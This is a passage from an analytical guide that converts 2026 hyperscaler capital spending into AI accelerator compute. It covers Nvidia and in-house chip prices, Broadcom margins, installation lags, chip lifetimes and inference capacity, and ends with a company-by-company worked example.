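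The worked example assumes that these two effects roughly cancel out and uses **$15,000 per H100e, with a range of $12,000–19,000**. The central figure matches the invented price in the first section by coincidence. The low end allows for a larger effect from Rubin, and the high end is close to the top of Epoch AI's range for the B300. The example does not adjust for a hyperscaler discount, because a 2–5% discount is small compared with this range and Nvidia says it charges uniform prices.

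At the central price, each $10 billion spent on Nvidia accelerators buys about 670,000 H100e, or 530,000 to 830,000 across the price range. These figures hold spending fixed. If higher chip prices also raise the accelerator share of capex, the number of chips will fall by less than these figures imply.

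## Account for cheaper in-house chips

Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips cost their owners about $5,000–6,000 per H100e, compared with $15,000 for Nvidia's accelerators in the worked example. Applying Nvidia's price to Alphabet's and Amazon's whole budgets would therefore understate the compute these companies add. Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA chips can also save money, but the two companies make too few of them to change a 2026 forecast.

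### Why in-house chips cost less

Google designs the overall architecture of the TPU. Broadcom, its design partner, handles the physical design and orders the chips from TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer. Google pays the manufacturing cost plus Broadcom's margin, while Nvidia's customers pay the manufacturing cost plus Nvidia's larger margin. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates what both kinds of chip cost to make:

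| | TPUv7 | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing cost, $ | about 5,000 | about 6,400 |
| Price to the buyer, $ | 12,000 | 32,000 |
| H100e per chip | 2.3 | 2.53 |
| Manufacturing cost per H100e, $ | 2,200 | 2,500 |
| Price per H100e, $ | 5,200 | 12,600 |

The TPU is 14% cheaper to make per H100e but 59% cheaper to buy, so most of the gap comes from the margins.

Amazon does more of the design work itself. It acquired its chip design team, Annapurna Labs, in 2015, according to Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026). Amazon still hires two outside design firms, Marvell and Alchip, but they reportedly earn much less from Trainium than Broadcom earns from the TPU.

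Design costs further widen the capex gap between in-house and Nvidia chips. US accounting rules generally treat chip design as research and development, which companies record as an operating expense. A hyperscaler's design costs therefore don't appear in its capex, but Nvidia's do, because Nvidia recovers them through its prices. Leaving out in-house design costs is correct when converting capex into chips, but not when judging whether a chip program saves money overall. A hypothetical design cost of $2 billion a year would add $1,000 per chip at 2 million chips a year and $20,000 per chip at 100,000.

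### Epoch AI's TPU method

Google does not publish the number of TPUs it buys. Epoch AI estimates it from Broadcom's accounts in six steps:

1. Take Broadcom's revenue from AI semiconductors, which was $12.2 billion in fiscal 2024 and about $20 billion in fiscal 2025.
2. Keep the part from custom accelerators, which Broadcom calls XPUs. Its managers put this at 65–70% of the total, and the rest is networking. That gives $8–8.5 billion for 2024 and about $13 billion for 2025.
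3. Subtract other customers' spending. Meta, the other main XPU customer in 2024, reported paying Broadcom about $1 billion that year, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.
4. Estimate what each TPU generation costs to make.
5. Add Broadcom's margin to get the price that Google pays.
6. Divide Google's spending by the average price, weighted by the mix of generations in production.

Epoch AI estimates that Google spent $12–13 billion on TPUs in 2025. It scaled up the 2024 figure by about 75%, the growth in Alphabet's capex. As a check, it assumed that Google accounted for 90% of Broadcom's XPU revenue, which gives about $12 billion. Outside analysts' models range from $11 billion to $13 billion. Because the first method assumes that TPU spending follows capex, it isn't independent evidence for a capex-based forecast.

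The manufacturing cost in step 4 has four parts: the main processor, its high-bandwidth memory, the packaging that joins them, and the power delivery, circuit board, assembly and testing. Epoch AI estimates the processor's cost from the price of a silicon wafer, the size of the chip and the share of chips that work. The results for recent generations are:

| TPU | Manufacturing cost, $ | Price to Google, $ | Median price, $ |
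|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | 950–1,400 | 2,000–3,500 | 2,700 |
| v5p | 2,300–2,900 | 5,000–7,600 | 6,000 |
| v6e | 1,600–1,900 | 3,400–5,000 | 4,100 |
| v7 | 4,600–5,500 | 9,800–14,700 | 12,000 |

These prices cover the TPU module without networking. Other estimates for the v7 range from $8,000 to $13,000. The $8,000 figure comes from a research firm whose prices for the v5e, v5p and v6e closely match Epoch AI's, so a lower price is possible.

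### Broadcom's margin

Broadcom does not report its margin on TPUs. Epoch AI uses about 60%, with a range of 50–65%, and the bank UBS estimated 55%. In early 2026 Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, rejected a suggestion of 45–50% and said AI margins would be fairly consistent with those on the company's other semiconductors. A chip that costs $5,000 to make would sell for $10,000 at a 50% margin, $12,500 at 60% and $14,300 at 65%.

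Broadcom's results for the quarter that ended in early August 2026 allow a rough check. Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the earnings call, gives these figures:

- The semiconductor division had revenue of $20.8 billion and a gross margin of about 67%. The finance chief first said 76% and corrected it later in the call.
- AI revenue was $16.7 billion, and XPUs made up 73% of it, or $12.2 billion.
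- The division's other products therefore brought in $8.6 billion.

If those other products earned margins of 70–80%, XPUs must have earned 58–65% to bring the division's average to 67%. This supports the upper half of Epoch AI's range, although the 70–80% figure is an assumption. The finance chief also said XPUs contain more and more memory, which lowers Broadcom's overall margin. As with Nvidia, the margin can therefore fall even as the price rises.

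### Which TPU generation is in production

The production mix affects the number of chips more than any other input. A budget of $3 billion a quarter buys about 730,000 v6e chips or 250,000 v7 chips. Google's suppliers tend to switch quickly from one generation to the next, whereas Nvidia's generations overlap for several quarters. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that in January 2026 Epoch began assuming faster transitions and slightly lower margins. Its estimate of total TPU compute rose by 36%, even though its estimates of the number of chips and their total cost rose by only 5% and 3%.

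The latest figures are much higher than those for 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that Broadcom shipped **about 800,000 TPUs, or 2 million H100e**, in the third quarter. Chip shipments rose by about 65% from the previous quarter and their total compute doubled, which implies about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e in the second quarter. The average TPU therefore went from about 2.1 to 2.5 H100e. By then, Broadcom was delivering the v7 in high volume and had started shipping its successor, the TPU 8i, which has more memory.

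Dividing the $12.2 billion of XPU revenue by 2 million H100e gives $6,100 per H100e. The actual TPU price should be lower, because the revenue includes chips that Broadcom made for OpenAI. This check is rough because Epoch AI's quarter and Broadcom's may cover different months, but it makes a TPU price far above $5,200 per H100e unlikely.

Peddie's *Google TPU roadmap & custom silicon scaling* reports that production forecasts for 2026 rose from about 2 million TPUs to about 4 million. Four million looks high next to Epoch AI's estimates, which total about 1.3 million for the second and third quarters. The first and fourth quarters would have to supply the other 2.7 million.

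### Trainium, Maia and MTIA

Trainium estimates are weaker because no supplier publishes revenue figures from which Amazon's spending can be inferred. The best evidence on volume is one sentence in Amazon's February 2026 results, which put the number of Trainium2 chips "landed" at 1.4 million. "Landed" could mean either delivered or running.

Before that disclosure, Epoch AI had estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips. It counted about 1 million at two large Amazon sites, partly from satellite images, and guessed what share of the total those sites held. The real total was 44% lower than the estimate. Epoch AI has less confidence in its Trainium figures than in its figures for any other chip designer.

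The price is even less certain than the volume, since it rests on a single SemiAnalysis estimate of about $4,000 per Trainium2. Epoch AI finds this plausible because Amazon does much of the design itself and even Nvidia's more complex B200 costs only about $6,400 to make. If the true price were $6,000, each dollar spent on Trainium2 would buy a third less compute. Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025, but Epoch AI's methodology gives neither a volume nor a price for it.

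Epoch AI does not track Microsoft's Maia or Meta's MTIA chips, and says that both companies produce far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, November 2025) described Microsoft's chip program as struggling. Meta's program is about to grow. Broadcom expected to start production shipments of a new MTIA chip between August and October 2026, and it plans to supply Meta with 3 gigawatts of MTIA chips through 2028. A forecast for 2027 or 2028 should therefore include MTIA once a price is available.

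### Prices side by side

| Chip | Price per chip, $ | H100e per chip | Price per H100e, $ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v6e | 4,100 | 0.93 | 4,400 |
| TPU v7 | 12,000 | 2.3 | 5,200 |
| TPU 8i | No estimate | – | – |
| Trainium2 | 4,000 | 0.67 | 6,000 |
| Trainium3 | No estimate | – | – |
| Nvidia B200 | 37,200 | 2.53 | 14,700 |
| Nvidia B300 | 43,100 | 2.53 | 17,100 |

The range for the v7 is $4,300–6,400 per H100e. The Nvidia prices are Epoch AI's revenue per GPU, not bare-chip prices.

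The TPU and Trainium prices are what Google and Amazon pay their suppliers. Epoch AI warns that this makes the chips look cheaper than they would be for an outside buyer. The supplier's price is appropriate for converting the two companies' own capex into compute, but not for converting Anthropic's spending. Patel and colleagues value Anthropic's first 400,000 TPUs at about $10 billion in finished racks, or $25,000 per chip, twice the price of the module alone.

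### How to blend a mixed budget

When a company buys several kinds of chip, the forecaster should convert each part of the budget separately and add the results:

**new H100e = (spending on chip A ÷ price of A) + (spending on chip B ÷ price of B) + ...**

Suppose a company spends $10 billion on accelerators, 60% of it on Nvidia chips at $15,000 per H100e and 40% on TPUs at $5,500 per H100e.

- Nvidia: $6 billion ÷ $15,000 = 400,000 H100e.
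- TPU: $4 billion ÷ $5,500 = 727,000 H100e.
- Total: 1,127,000 H100e, or about $8,900 per H100e.

Averaging the two prices first gives a different answer. The weighted average is 0.6 × $15,000 + 0.4 × $5,500 = $11,200, and $10 billion divided by that is 893,000 H100e, which is 21% too low. The average goes wrong because it weights the prices by dollars, although a dollar spent on TPUs buys almost three times as much compute. The size of the error depends on the mix:

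| Share of spending on TPUs | Correct total, H100e | Using the averaged price | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 667,000 | 667,000 | 0% |
| 20% | 897,000 | 763,000 | −15% |
| 40% | 1,127,000 | 893,000 | −21% |
| 60% | 1,358,000 | 1,075,000 | −21% |
| 80% | 1,588,000 | 1,351,000 | −15% |
| 100% | 1,818,000 | 1,818,000 | 0% |

Averaging the prices is correct if the shares refer to compute instead of spending. In the 60/40 example, TPUs supply 65% of the H100e, and 0.35 × $15,000 + 0.65 × $5,500 gives about $8,900. A forecaster who reads that a company's fleet is "65% TPU" needs to know whether that is a share of compute or of spending. Treating a 65% share of compute as a share of spending would give 1.4 million H100e, about a quarter too many.

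### What a lower margin does to the whole data center

Chips are only part of a data center's cost, so a threefold difference in chip prices makes a much smaller difference to the full cost per H100e. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports Bernstein's estimate that cutting the chip supplier's margin to around 50% would let the same money buy nearly 19% more racks. In the earlier example of a $100 data center with GPUs at 39% of the cost, lowering the margin from 70% to 50% cut the GPU price by 40% and the total cost to $84.40. The same money then buys 18.5% more racks (100 ÷ 84.4 = 1.185), which agrees with Bernstein's estimate.

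The article also gives a capex saving of 19%, which does not fit these inputs. Buying 18.5% more racks with the same money means each rack costs about 16% less. To save 19%, the price cut would have to apply to 47.5% of the data center's cost instead of 39%.

Bernstein's calculation changes only the margin on the GPUs. Patel and colleagues compared complete systems and found a larger gap. They estimate that owning and running a TPUv7 costs Google about 44% less than a GB200, partly because Nvidia also earns its margin on the CPUs, switches and cables in its systems. The TPU's peak speed is about 10% lower, so the saving per rated operation is about 38%, and a dollar buys about 1.6 times as much compute. A forecaster who uses the full cost per H100e should therefore expect in-house chips to raise compute per dollar by a factor of between 1.2 and 1.6, well below the almost threefold difference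 in chip prices.

On Broadcom's September call, Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon calculated that Broadcom would earn $11–12 billion per gigawatt in 2027 and 2028, compared with about $40 billion for a competitor. Broadcom's CEO, Hock Tan, replied that an XPU (a custom AI chip) costs less than half as much as a GPU. Tan has an interest in saying so, and the revenue comparison probably exaggerates the gap because Rasgon divided Broadcom's expected revenue by the roughly 30 gigawatts that customers want. Tan expects somewhat less than that to be deployed in the two years, which would raise the revenue per gigawatt.

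### Objections to counting in-house chips this way

**Software.** Nvidia's chips come with CUDA, a mature set of programming tools that most AI developers already use. TPUs take more work to use, and Google long kept its best tools to itself. The extra work matters less for the companies that buy the most TPUs. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on them, and Anthropic employs former Google engineers who know the chips well. SemiAnalysis reported in 2026 that TorchTPU, a new set of tools for outside users, was developing quickly. The extra engineering costs money, but mostly in salaries, so it doesn't reduce the number of chips that a given amount of capex buys.

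An H100e of TPU compute might do less useful work per rated operation than an H100e of Nvidia compute. Patel and colleagues argue that it does more in training. Nvidia rates its chips at a clock speed they cannot sustain, and even in tests designed to maximize speed, Blackwell reached only 70–80% of its rating. Google had less reason to inflate its ratings because it used to keep its TPUs for itself and its cloud customers.

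They also calculate that if a GB300 uses 30% of its rated speed for useful training work, a TPUv7 breaks even on cost per unit of that work at only about 15%. They think Google could reach 40%, which would make the cost 62% lower than on the GB300. The break-even point is safer to rely on because it depends only on their cost estimates, whereas the 40% is a judgment about skilled users.

Two parts of the objection still hold. The v6e has the lowest price in the table but only two stacks of memory, compared with five on the H100, so developers have to divide large models carefully among many chips. H100e also doesn't count the B300's faster 4-bit speed. The v6e performs 3.9 times as many 8-bit operations per dollar as the B300, but only 2.5 times as many of Epoch AI's bit-operations per dollar.

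A hyperscaler cannot move its whole budget to TPUs at $5,500 per H100e, because there are not enough of them. Broadcom expects about $115 billion of AI revenue in fiscal 2027, and its CEO, Hock Tan, said demand exceeds this, according to Constellation Research's *Broadcom reports strong Q3, sees AI chip revenue accelerating in Q4*. Production is limited by the supply of advanced wafers, memory and substrates (the layers that connect a chip to its circuit board). Google also competes for Broadcom's output with Anthropic, which Tan expects to become Broadcom's largest XPU customer in 2027.

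Supply is growing fast. TPU compute doubled in one quarter, and Broadcom will open its own substrate plant in Singapore in fiscal 2027. But the growth is uneven. In November 2026 the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported that Google had cut its 2027 plans for the TPU 8i by about 1 million chips, or 20% (TMTPost, *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*). Google plans to buy more of the TPU 8t, which it develops with MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip company. An estimate based only on Broadcom's revenue will miss those chips.

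The practical approach is to cap estimated spending on in-house chips at what suppliers can deliver and price the rest of the budget at Nvidia's rate.

### In-house chips in the worked example

For Alphabet, the cap comes from Broadcom's forecast of $58 billion in AI revenue for fiscal 2026. XPUs made up 73% of AI revenue in the August quarter and a little over 60% in the quarter before, according to MarketBeat. At those shares, XPU revenue for the year would be $35–42 billion. HSBC forecast that Google would account for 78% of that, or $27–33 billion. Some of those TPUs probably go to Anthropic or into Alphabet's inventory for resale, so the worked example uses $25 billion. This is 40% of Alphabet's $62 billion accelerator budget, the same mix as in the 60/40 example. The other $37 billion would be a lot for Alphabet to spend on Nvidia chips, so the budget may be too high.

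Amazon's in-house share is smaller. It received about 1.1 million Trainium2 chips in 2025, which cost about $4.4 billion at $4,000 each. If accelerators were 24% of its $128 billion of capex that year, Trainium2 was 14% of its accelerator spending. The pace of installation also limits the 2026 share. If Amazon installed 570,000 chips a quarter and every one were a $4,000 Trainium, the year's chips would cost $9.1 billion, or 17% of the $53 billion budget. Trainium3 may cost more than $4,000, so the range extends above 17%.

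| Company | In-house share of accelerator spending | In-house price per H100e, $ |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 40% (30–50%) | 5,500 (4,300–7,000) |
| Amazon | 15% (5–25%) | 6,000 (4,500–9,000) |
| Meta | 0% | – |
| Microsoft | 0% | – |

The TPU price is slightly above the v7's $5,200 to allow for the 8i's extra memory. Amazon's low share of in-house chips would justify raising accelerators' share of its IT equipment spending from 50% to about 55%. The worked example keeps 50% because the slow pace of installation suggests Amazon's accelerator budget is already generous.

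## Turn chips bought into compute in service

Chips take weeks or months to get from the supplier to a running data center, so a fast-growing company buys more compute in a year than it brings into service. In 2026, the four companies in the worked example bring into service about 83% as much compute as they buy (plausible range 63–94%). Retirements are too small to matter in 2026.

### From the supplier's sale to first use

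Nvidia often sells its chips to server makers, who build them into finished systems for the final customer. The same chip therefore enters different records on different dates:

| Step | What changes in the records |
|---|---|
| Nvidia delivers the chip to a server maker | Nvidia's revenue |
| The server maker delivers the finished server to the hyperscaler | The server maker's revenue and, at Microsoft, capex |
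| The hyperscaler pays | Capex at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta, which use cash measures |
| The hyperscaler installs, connects and tests the server | Nothing |
| The server runs its first job | Capacity in service |

A hyperscaler may pay for chips before or after delivery. A chip that Nvidia sells in November could be counted in Microsoft's capex in December and enter service in February.

Epoch AI dates hyperscalers' Nvidia chips from the first step, and warns that this may overstate what they bought in any one quarter. These ownership figures leave out Nvidia's inventory, which was $21 billion at the end of 2025, about 30% of a recent quarter's sales. Epoch AI bases its SpaceX estimate mostly on the capacity running at the company's data centers, so the estimate tends to trail what SpaceX owns. Comparing SpaceX's fleet with a hyperscaler's therefore means comparing chips counted at different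 steps.

### How long the steps take

The most detailed estimates are for the neocloud CoreWeave, which disclosed its power capacity every quarter in 2025. Epoch AI modeled the time from Nvidia's sale to CoreWeave's first use of the chips:

| Quarter of 2025 | Capacity added, megawatts | Median lag, quarters |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | 60 | 1.0 |
| April–June | 50 | 1.0 |
| July–September | 120 | 0.8 |
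| October–December | 260 | 0.4 (about five weeks) |

The one-quarter lag has good support. CoreWeave's presentations showed three months between buying GPUs and earning revenue from them. CoreWeave also made GB200 systems generally available in February 2025, a quarter after Nvidia first recorded significant B200 sales.

There is less evidence for the five-week lag. Epoch AI reasons that CoreWeave could not afford to leave so many chips idle. The 260 megawatts added in the last quarter would power about 120,000 Blackwell GPUs, and at $30,000–40,000 each, buying them a full quarter early would tie up $3.6–4.8 billion. CoreWeave's managers also said they had deployed more than 50,000 GPUs "within weeks" of getting access to the data center. But those weeks are counted from when they got access, so the chips could already have been waiting for some time.

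On these assumptions, CoreWeave owned about 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and 8% of them were waiting for power.

Data center construction can delay chips for longer. For large sites, Epoch AI assumes 150 days from a finished roof to first operation, which allows time to fit out the interior, install racks and connect the network. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing after 150 days, Epoch AI postpones the date until there is evidence of both. Some companies call a site "operational" when it first draws power, and others when its first computing cluster comes online.

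A large site fills up in stages after it starts operating. Stargate Abilene had about 100,000 Blackwell GPUs by September 2025, and its planned 400,000-GPU phase was still incomplete in April 2026, according to Epoch AI.

If a building is late and the company already has the chips for it, they sit idle and the lag between purchase and service grows. If the company has not bought the chips yet, it delays the purchase and capex falls. Microsoft's late third-party capacity had the second effect, since it lowered the company's guidance. A forecaster who uses the lower guidance and also lengthens the lag counts the same delay twice.

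The worked example uses a lag of one quarter, with a range of 0.4 to two quarters. The high end allows for 150 days (1.6 quarters) of fitting out, plus some time for server assembly. One quarter may be slightly too long, because CoreWeave's lags are measured from Nvidia's sale and capex usually comes later.

### The stock equation with a delay

The stock equation in the first section assumed that chips enter service as soon as the company buys them. If there is a delay between purchase and service, a year's additions are the compute that came online that year, regardless of when the company bought it.

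Take an invented company that owns 2 million H100e at the start of year 1, of which it bought 1.2 million the year before. It buys 2.5 times as much each year, spread evenly over the months, and retires nothing. With a six-month delay, half of each year's purchases start work the following year:

- At the start of year 1, 0.6 million H100e are waiting, so 1.4 million are in service.
- During year 1 the company buys 3 million. The 0.6 million that were waiting come online, along with half of the new purchases.
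- The stock in service at the end of the year is 1.4 + 0.6 + 1.5 = 3.5 million H100e. Without the delay it would be 5 million.

The table continues the calculation and compares the results with those for a company that starts with the same 2 million but increases its purchases by only 20% a year. All figures except those in the last row are in millions of H100e.

| End of year | Fast growth, no delay | Fast growth, six-month delay | Slow growth, no delay | Slow growth, six-month delay |
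|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2 | 12.5 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 | 31.3 | 21.9 | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| **Reduction from the delay** | | **30%** | | **8%** |

The delay affects the fast-growing company more because more of its chips are recent purchases. At the end of year 3, it has bought 60% of its chips within the past 12 months, compared with 17% for the slow-growing company.

The delay does not change the growth rate, though. Both versions of the fast-growing company multiply their stock by 2.5 every year. A constant delay affects how much compute exists on a given date, but a growth forecast needs adjusting only if the delay is getting longer or shorter.

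If purchases rise smoothly instead of jumping each January, a short formula gives the reduction:

**share of purchased compute not yet in service = 1 − G^(−delay in years)**

Here G is the factor by which purchases grow each year.

| Delay | G = 1.2 | G = 1.8 | G = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 quarters | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| One quarter | 4% | 14% | 20% |
| Two quarters | 9% | 25% | 37% |

The formula gives 37% for the fast-growing company instead of 30%, because smooth growth puts more of each year's purchases in the last months of the year. The same percentages apply to a single year's additions.

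For the four companies, G is probably between 1.8 and 2.5. Their capex is rising from about $400 billion in 2025 to $730 billion in 2026, a factor of 1.8, and the compute sold worldwide each quarter is growing about 2.5 times per year. With a one-quarter lag, chips bought in the last quarter of 2026 enter service in 2027, while the smaller number bought in the last quarter of 2025 enter service in 2026. The compute entering service in 2026 is therefore 80–86% of the compute bought that year. The worked example uses the middle of that range, **83%, with a range of 63–94%**.

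### How long chips stay in service

Alphabet spreads the cost of its servers over an estimated accounting life of six years, so $60 billion of servers adds $10 billion a year to its expenses. The company can keep running the servers after that, or remove them earlier and write off their remaining value, so the accounting life is only a rough guide to when chips leave service.

There is little direct evidence on chip retirement. Epoch AI says AI hardware generally lasts several years, though exactly how long is disputed, and many chips sold in 2023 or earlier are probably still running. Its CoreWeave estimate assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023, but that fleet included many low-power chips. The estimate assumes no retirements in 2026 because demand for older GPUs remains strong.

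Low running costs are another reason to keep old chips. At the electricity cost in the earlier gigawatt estimates, an H100's 1,472 watts of IT power cost roughly $880 a year, or 10 cents an hour. Epoch AI assumes that CoreWeave rents out an H100 for $2 an hour. Even if the rent fell by three quarters, to 50 cents, it would be five times the electricity cost. A company with no spare power may still replace its H100s early, since newer chips do more work per watt.

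The test below uses sales data to show how much the assumed chip life matters. The quarterly estimates in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* add up to about 0.3 million H100e for 2022 and 1.3 million for 2023. The test starts with a world total of 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, 10 million of it bought that year, and assumes buyers add 25 million a year from 2026 through 2029.

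| Service life | Reduction in world stock, end of 2026 | Reduction, end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Three years | 4% | 35% |
| Five years | 0% | 4% |
| Seven years | 0% | under 1% |

The assumed chip lifetime hardly affects the 2026 estimate. A three-year life would remove only the chips sold through 2023, about 1.6 million H100e out of 40 million, so the worked example retires none. By 2029, a three-year life would remove all chips bought through 2026, or 40 million H100e out of 115 million. Assuming seven years instead of five makes little difference through 2029, because buyers acquired so few chips before 2025. A forecast to the end of the decade depends mainly on whether chips last three years or at least five, and evidence from CoreWeave and running costs suggests at least five.

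### Why peak speed is not useful output

A chip in service rarely works at its rated speed. Utilization is the share of the rated operations that a chip actually performs for the user's task, and it can be low even when the chip is never switched off. A simple estimate of useful output is:

**useful FLOP/s = rated FLOP/s × share of hours in use × utilization during those hours**

Suppose customers use one million H100e 80% of the time, as Epoch AI assumes for CoreWeave, and training software reaches 30% of the rated speed, as in the earlier comparison of Nvidia's chips with TPUs. The chips then average 24% of their rated speed, or about 4.7 × 10²⁰ useful operations per second. Over a year, that is about 1.5 × 10²⁸ operations. Forecasters need a total like this to judge how large a training run could be.

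Memory speed often limits how fast a chip can run a trained model. The chip first processes the user's whole prompt at once, which is mostly arithmetic. It then writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, the system has to read the model's parameters from memory again, so the arithmetic circuits are idle for much of this stage.

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) works this out for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, on a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so one full read takes about 0.87 milliseconds. A 1,000-token answer needs 1,000 reads, or 868 milliseconds. Users whose requests run at the same time share those reads. Each user with an 8,000-token prompt adds about 1.5 milliseconds of arithmetic and 0.5 milliseconds of memory time.

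| Users at once | Arithmetic, milliseconds | Memory, milliseconds | Share of time arithmetic is busy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 150 | 919 | 16% |
| 400 | 600 | 1,069 | 56% |
| 869 | 1,304 | 1,304 | 100% |

With 100 users, a chip with twice the FLOP/s but the same memory would produce no more tokens. Serving more users at once uses more of the chip's FLOP/s, but each user waits longer for an answer.

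The table assumes perfect hardware and software. When Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real tests, the chips reached about 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed. The memory figure is low partly because it includes the time GPUs spend passing data to one another, which the model does not count separately. These losses and a small fixed delay per token cut a rack's estimated output from 640,000 to 400,000 tokens per second.

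Prompt length matters even more. Epoch AI estimates that all the GB200 and GB300 GPUs sold by the end of 2025 could generate 20 billion tokens per second for prompts of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million for prompts of 128,000. Token forecasts for the same hardware can therefore differ fortyfold depending on the assumed prompt length.

### The Inference Performance Index

Inference means running a trained model. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the communication between them as well as their FLOP/s. *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, also by Li, combined the index with chip sales data to get the first section's growth figures of 4.6 times for agent capacity and 2.6 times for 8-bit compute.

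Agents are especially demanding because they carry on long conversations and reuse most of the earlier text at each step. SemiAnalysis explains that the stored text fills the GPUs' fast memory, so the system has to move some of it to slower memory and pass it between servers. Better memory and faster links therefore help agents more than they help a user who asks one short question.

The two growth figures imply that, over the year, buyers added 1.6 times the 8-bit compute and 3.6 times the agent capacity they had at the start. If they retired nothing, each new H100e could run about 2.25 times as many agents as an average older one (3.6 ÷ 1.6).

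Measured gains can be far larger than chips' ratings suggest. In tests by SemiAnalysis, the GB200 rack system achieved up to 55 times the H100's performance, although a GB200 GPU's 8-bit rating is only 2.5 times the H100's. The 55-fold gain is a best case and a poor guide to the average across all work.

Epoch AI's estimates do not fully agree. In May 2026 it projected that inference capacity for a fixed model would grow 3.4-fold per year, the same rate as compute, even though memory speed was growing 4.1-fold per year. It assumed that every GPU was already in a 72-GPU rack, so the projection probably missed the gain from replacing smaller servers with racks. Much of that gain can happen only once. A forecaster who applies the 4.6-fold growth to later years assumes that each new generation will improve memory and communication as much as the last one did.

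The right measure depends on what the forecast is for:

| Forecast | Measure |
|---|---|
| Hardware that a company or country will own | H100e bought |
| Compute available on a given date | H100e in service, after the lag |
| Size of possible training runs | H100e in service × hours in use × training utilization |
| Number of AI agents that can run at once | Inference Performance Index |
| Agents that a site with limited power can run | Measured agents per megawatt |

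Artificial Analysis publishes the last of these measures. It replays recorded coding-agent sessions on real systems and counts how many agents can run at once while meeting set speed requirements. The worked example uses rated H100e because its prices are in dollars per H100e and the companies' guidance does not indicate how they will divide their chips between training and inference.

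## A full conversion of the 2026 guidance, and what changes the answer most

At the central values, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft buy about 19 million H100e in 2026 and bring about 16 million into service. Given the uncertainty in the inputs, the number brought into service could range from roughly 10 to 21 million. Most of that range comes from the installation delay, the accelerators' share of spending and Nvidia's price, and little of it comes from capex.

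### The conversion, company by company

The table follows the main formula from top to bottom. The results are calculations from this worked example, not estimates by the companies or Epoch AI.

| Step | Amazon | Alphabet | Meta | Microsoft | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capex, $ billion | 220 | 200 | 140 | 170 | 730 |
| Data centers' share of capex | 73% | 95% | 95% | In the next row | |
| IT equipment's share of that | 65% | 65% | 65% | 70% | |
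| Accelerators' share of that | 50% | 50% | 57% | 57% | |
| Accelerator spending, $ billion | 53 | 62 | 49 | 68 | 232 |
| In-house chips' share of accelerator spending | 15% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 14% |
| Blended price per H100e, $ | 12,200 | 8,900 | 15,000 | 15,000 | 12,100 |
| H100e bought, million | 4.3 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 4.5 | **19.1** |
| H100e brought into service, million | 3.6 | 5.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 | **15.9** |
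| Peak speed brought into service, 10²¹ FLOP/s | 7.1 | 11.5 | 5.4 | 7.4 | **31.4** |

The accelerators' share also removes ordinary servers, on the assumption that 85% of IT equipment is for AI.

Alphabet has the most steps, so it makes the best example:

- $200 billion × 0.95 × 0.65 × 0.50 = $62 billion of accelerators.
- 40% of that, or $24.8 billion, goes to TPUs. At $5,500 per H100e it buys 4.5 million H100e.
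- The other $37.2 billion goes to Nvidia. At $15,000 per H100e it buys 2.5 million.
- The total is 7.0 million H100e, of which the 83% service factor leaves 5.8 million.
- 5.8 million × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ = 1.15 × 10²² FLOP/s in dense 8-bit operations.

Alphabet spends less than Amazon but buys about 60% more compute, partly because Amazon also pays for warehouses and partly because Alphabet has its own chip, the TPU. Across the four companies, in-house chips account for 14% of accelerator spending and supply 31% of the compute.

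The in-service figures cover only compute added during 2026, so a year-end total must also include what a company already had. Epoch AI estimates that Alphabet owned 4.98 million H100e at the end of 2025. Adding Alphabet's in-service figure gives about 12 million at the end of 2026. The same sum for Meta gives about 5.6 million.

Creative Strategies' *The AI Infrastructure Buildout* splits $716 billion of 2026 hyperscaler capex about 66/34 between equipment and facilities. IT equipment is also 66% of data center spending in the table, but data centers account for only $654 billion of the $730 billion. Applying 66% to the full $730 billion would raise the total by about 11%, mostly by counting Amazon's warehouse spending as server spending.

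The blended price of $12,100 is close to what buyers paid a few months earlier. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold at the end of 2025 delivered about 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. An H100 performs about 1.58 × 10¹⁶ bit-operations per second, so the equivalent of one H100 cost about $11,300. This measure counts the B300's faster 4-bit speed, which H100e ignores, so a price based on 8-bit speed would be somewhat higher and closer to $12,100.

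Epoch AI also finds that performance per dollar has improved by about 49% a year. If that continued, the price would fall to about $9,300 by mid-2026, and the same money would buy 30% more compute than in the table. The worked example does not include this price drop because memory costs rose sharply during the year.

Oracle would add a little under 2 million H100e. Futurum Group's *AI Capex 2026* puts Oracle's projected capex at $50 billion, 136% more than in 2025. Nearly all of that is equipment, because Oracle leases its buildings. Treating all of it as equipment gives $50 billion × 0.57 ÷ $15,000 = 1.9 million H100e. That is about 40% of Microsoft's purchases for about 30% of its capex. The $50 billion is for Oracle's fiscal 2026, whereas the table uses the calendar year.

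### Microsoft by the full-cost method

Microsoft is the simplest company to convert a second way, because it buys few in-house chips and has no warehouses. The full-cost method uses these inputs:

- **AI capex:** $170 billion × 0.85 = $144.5 billion.
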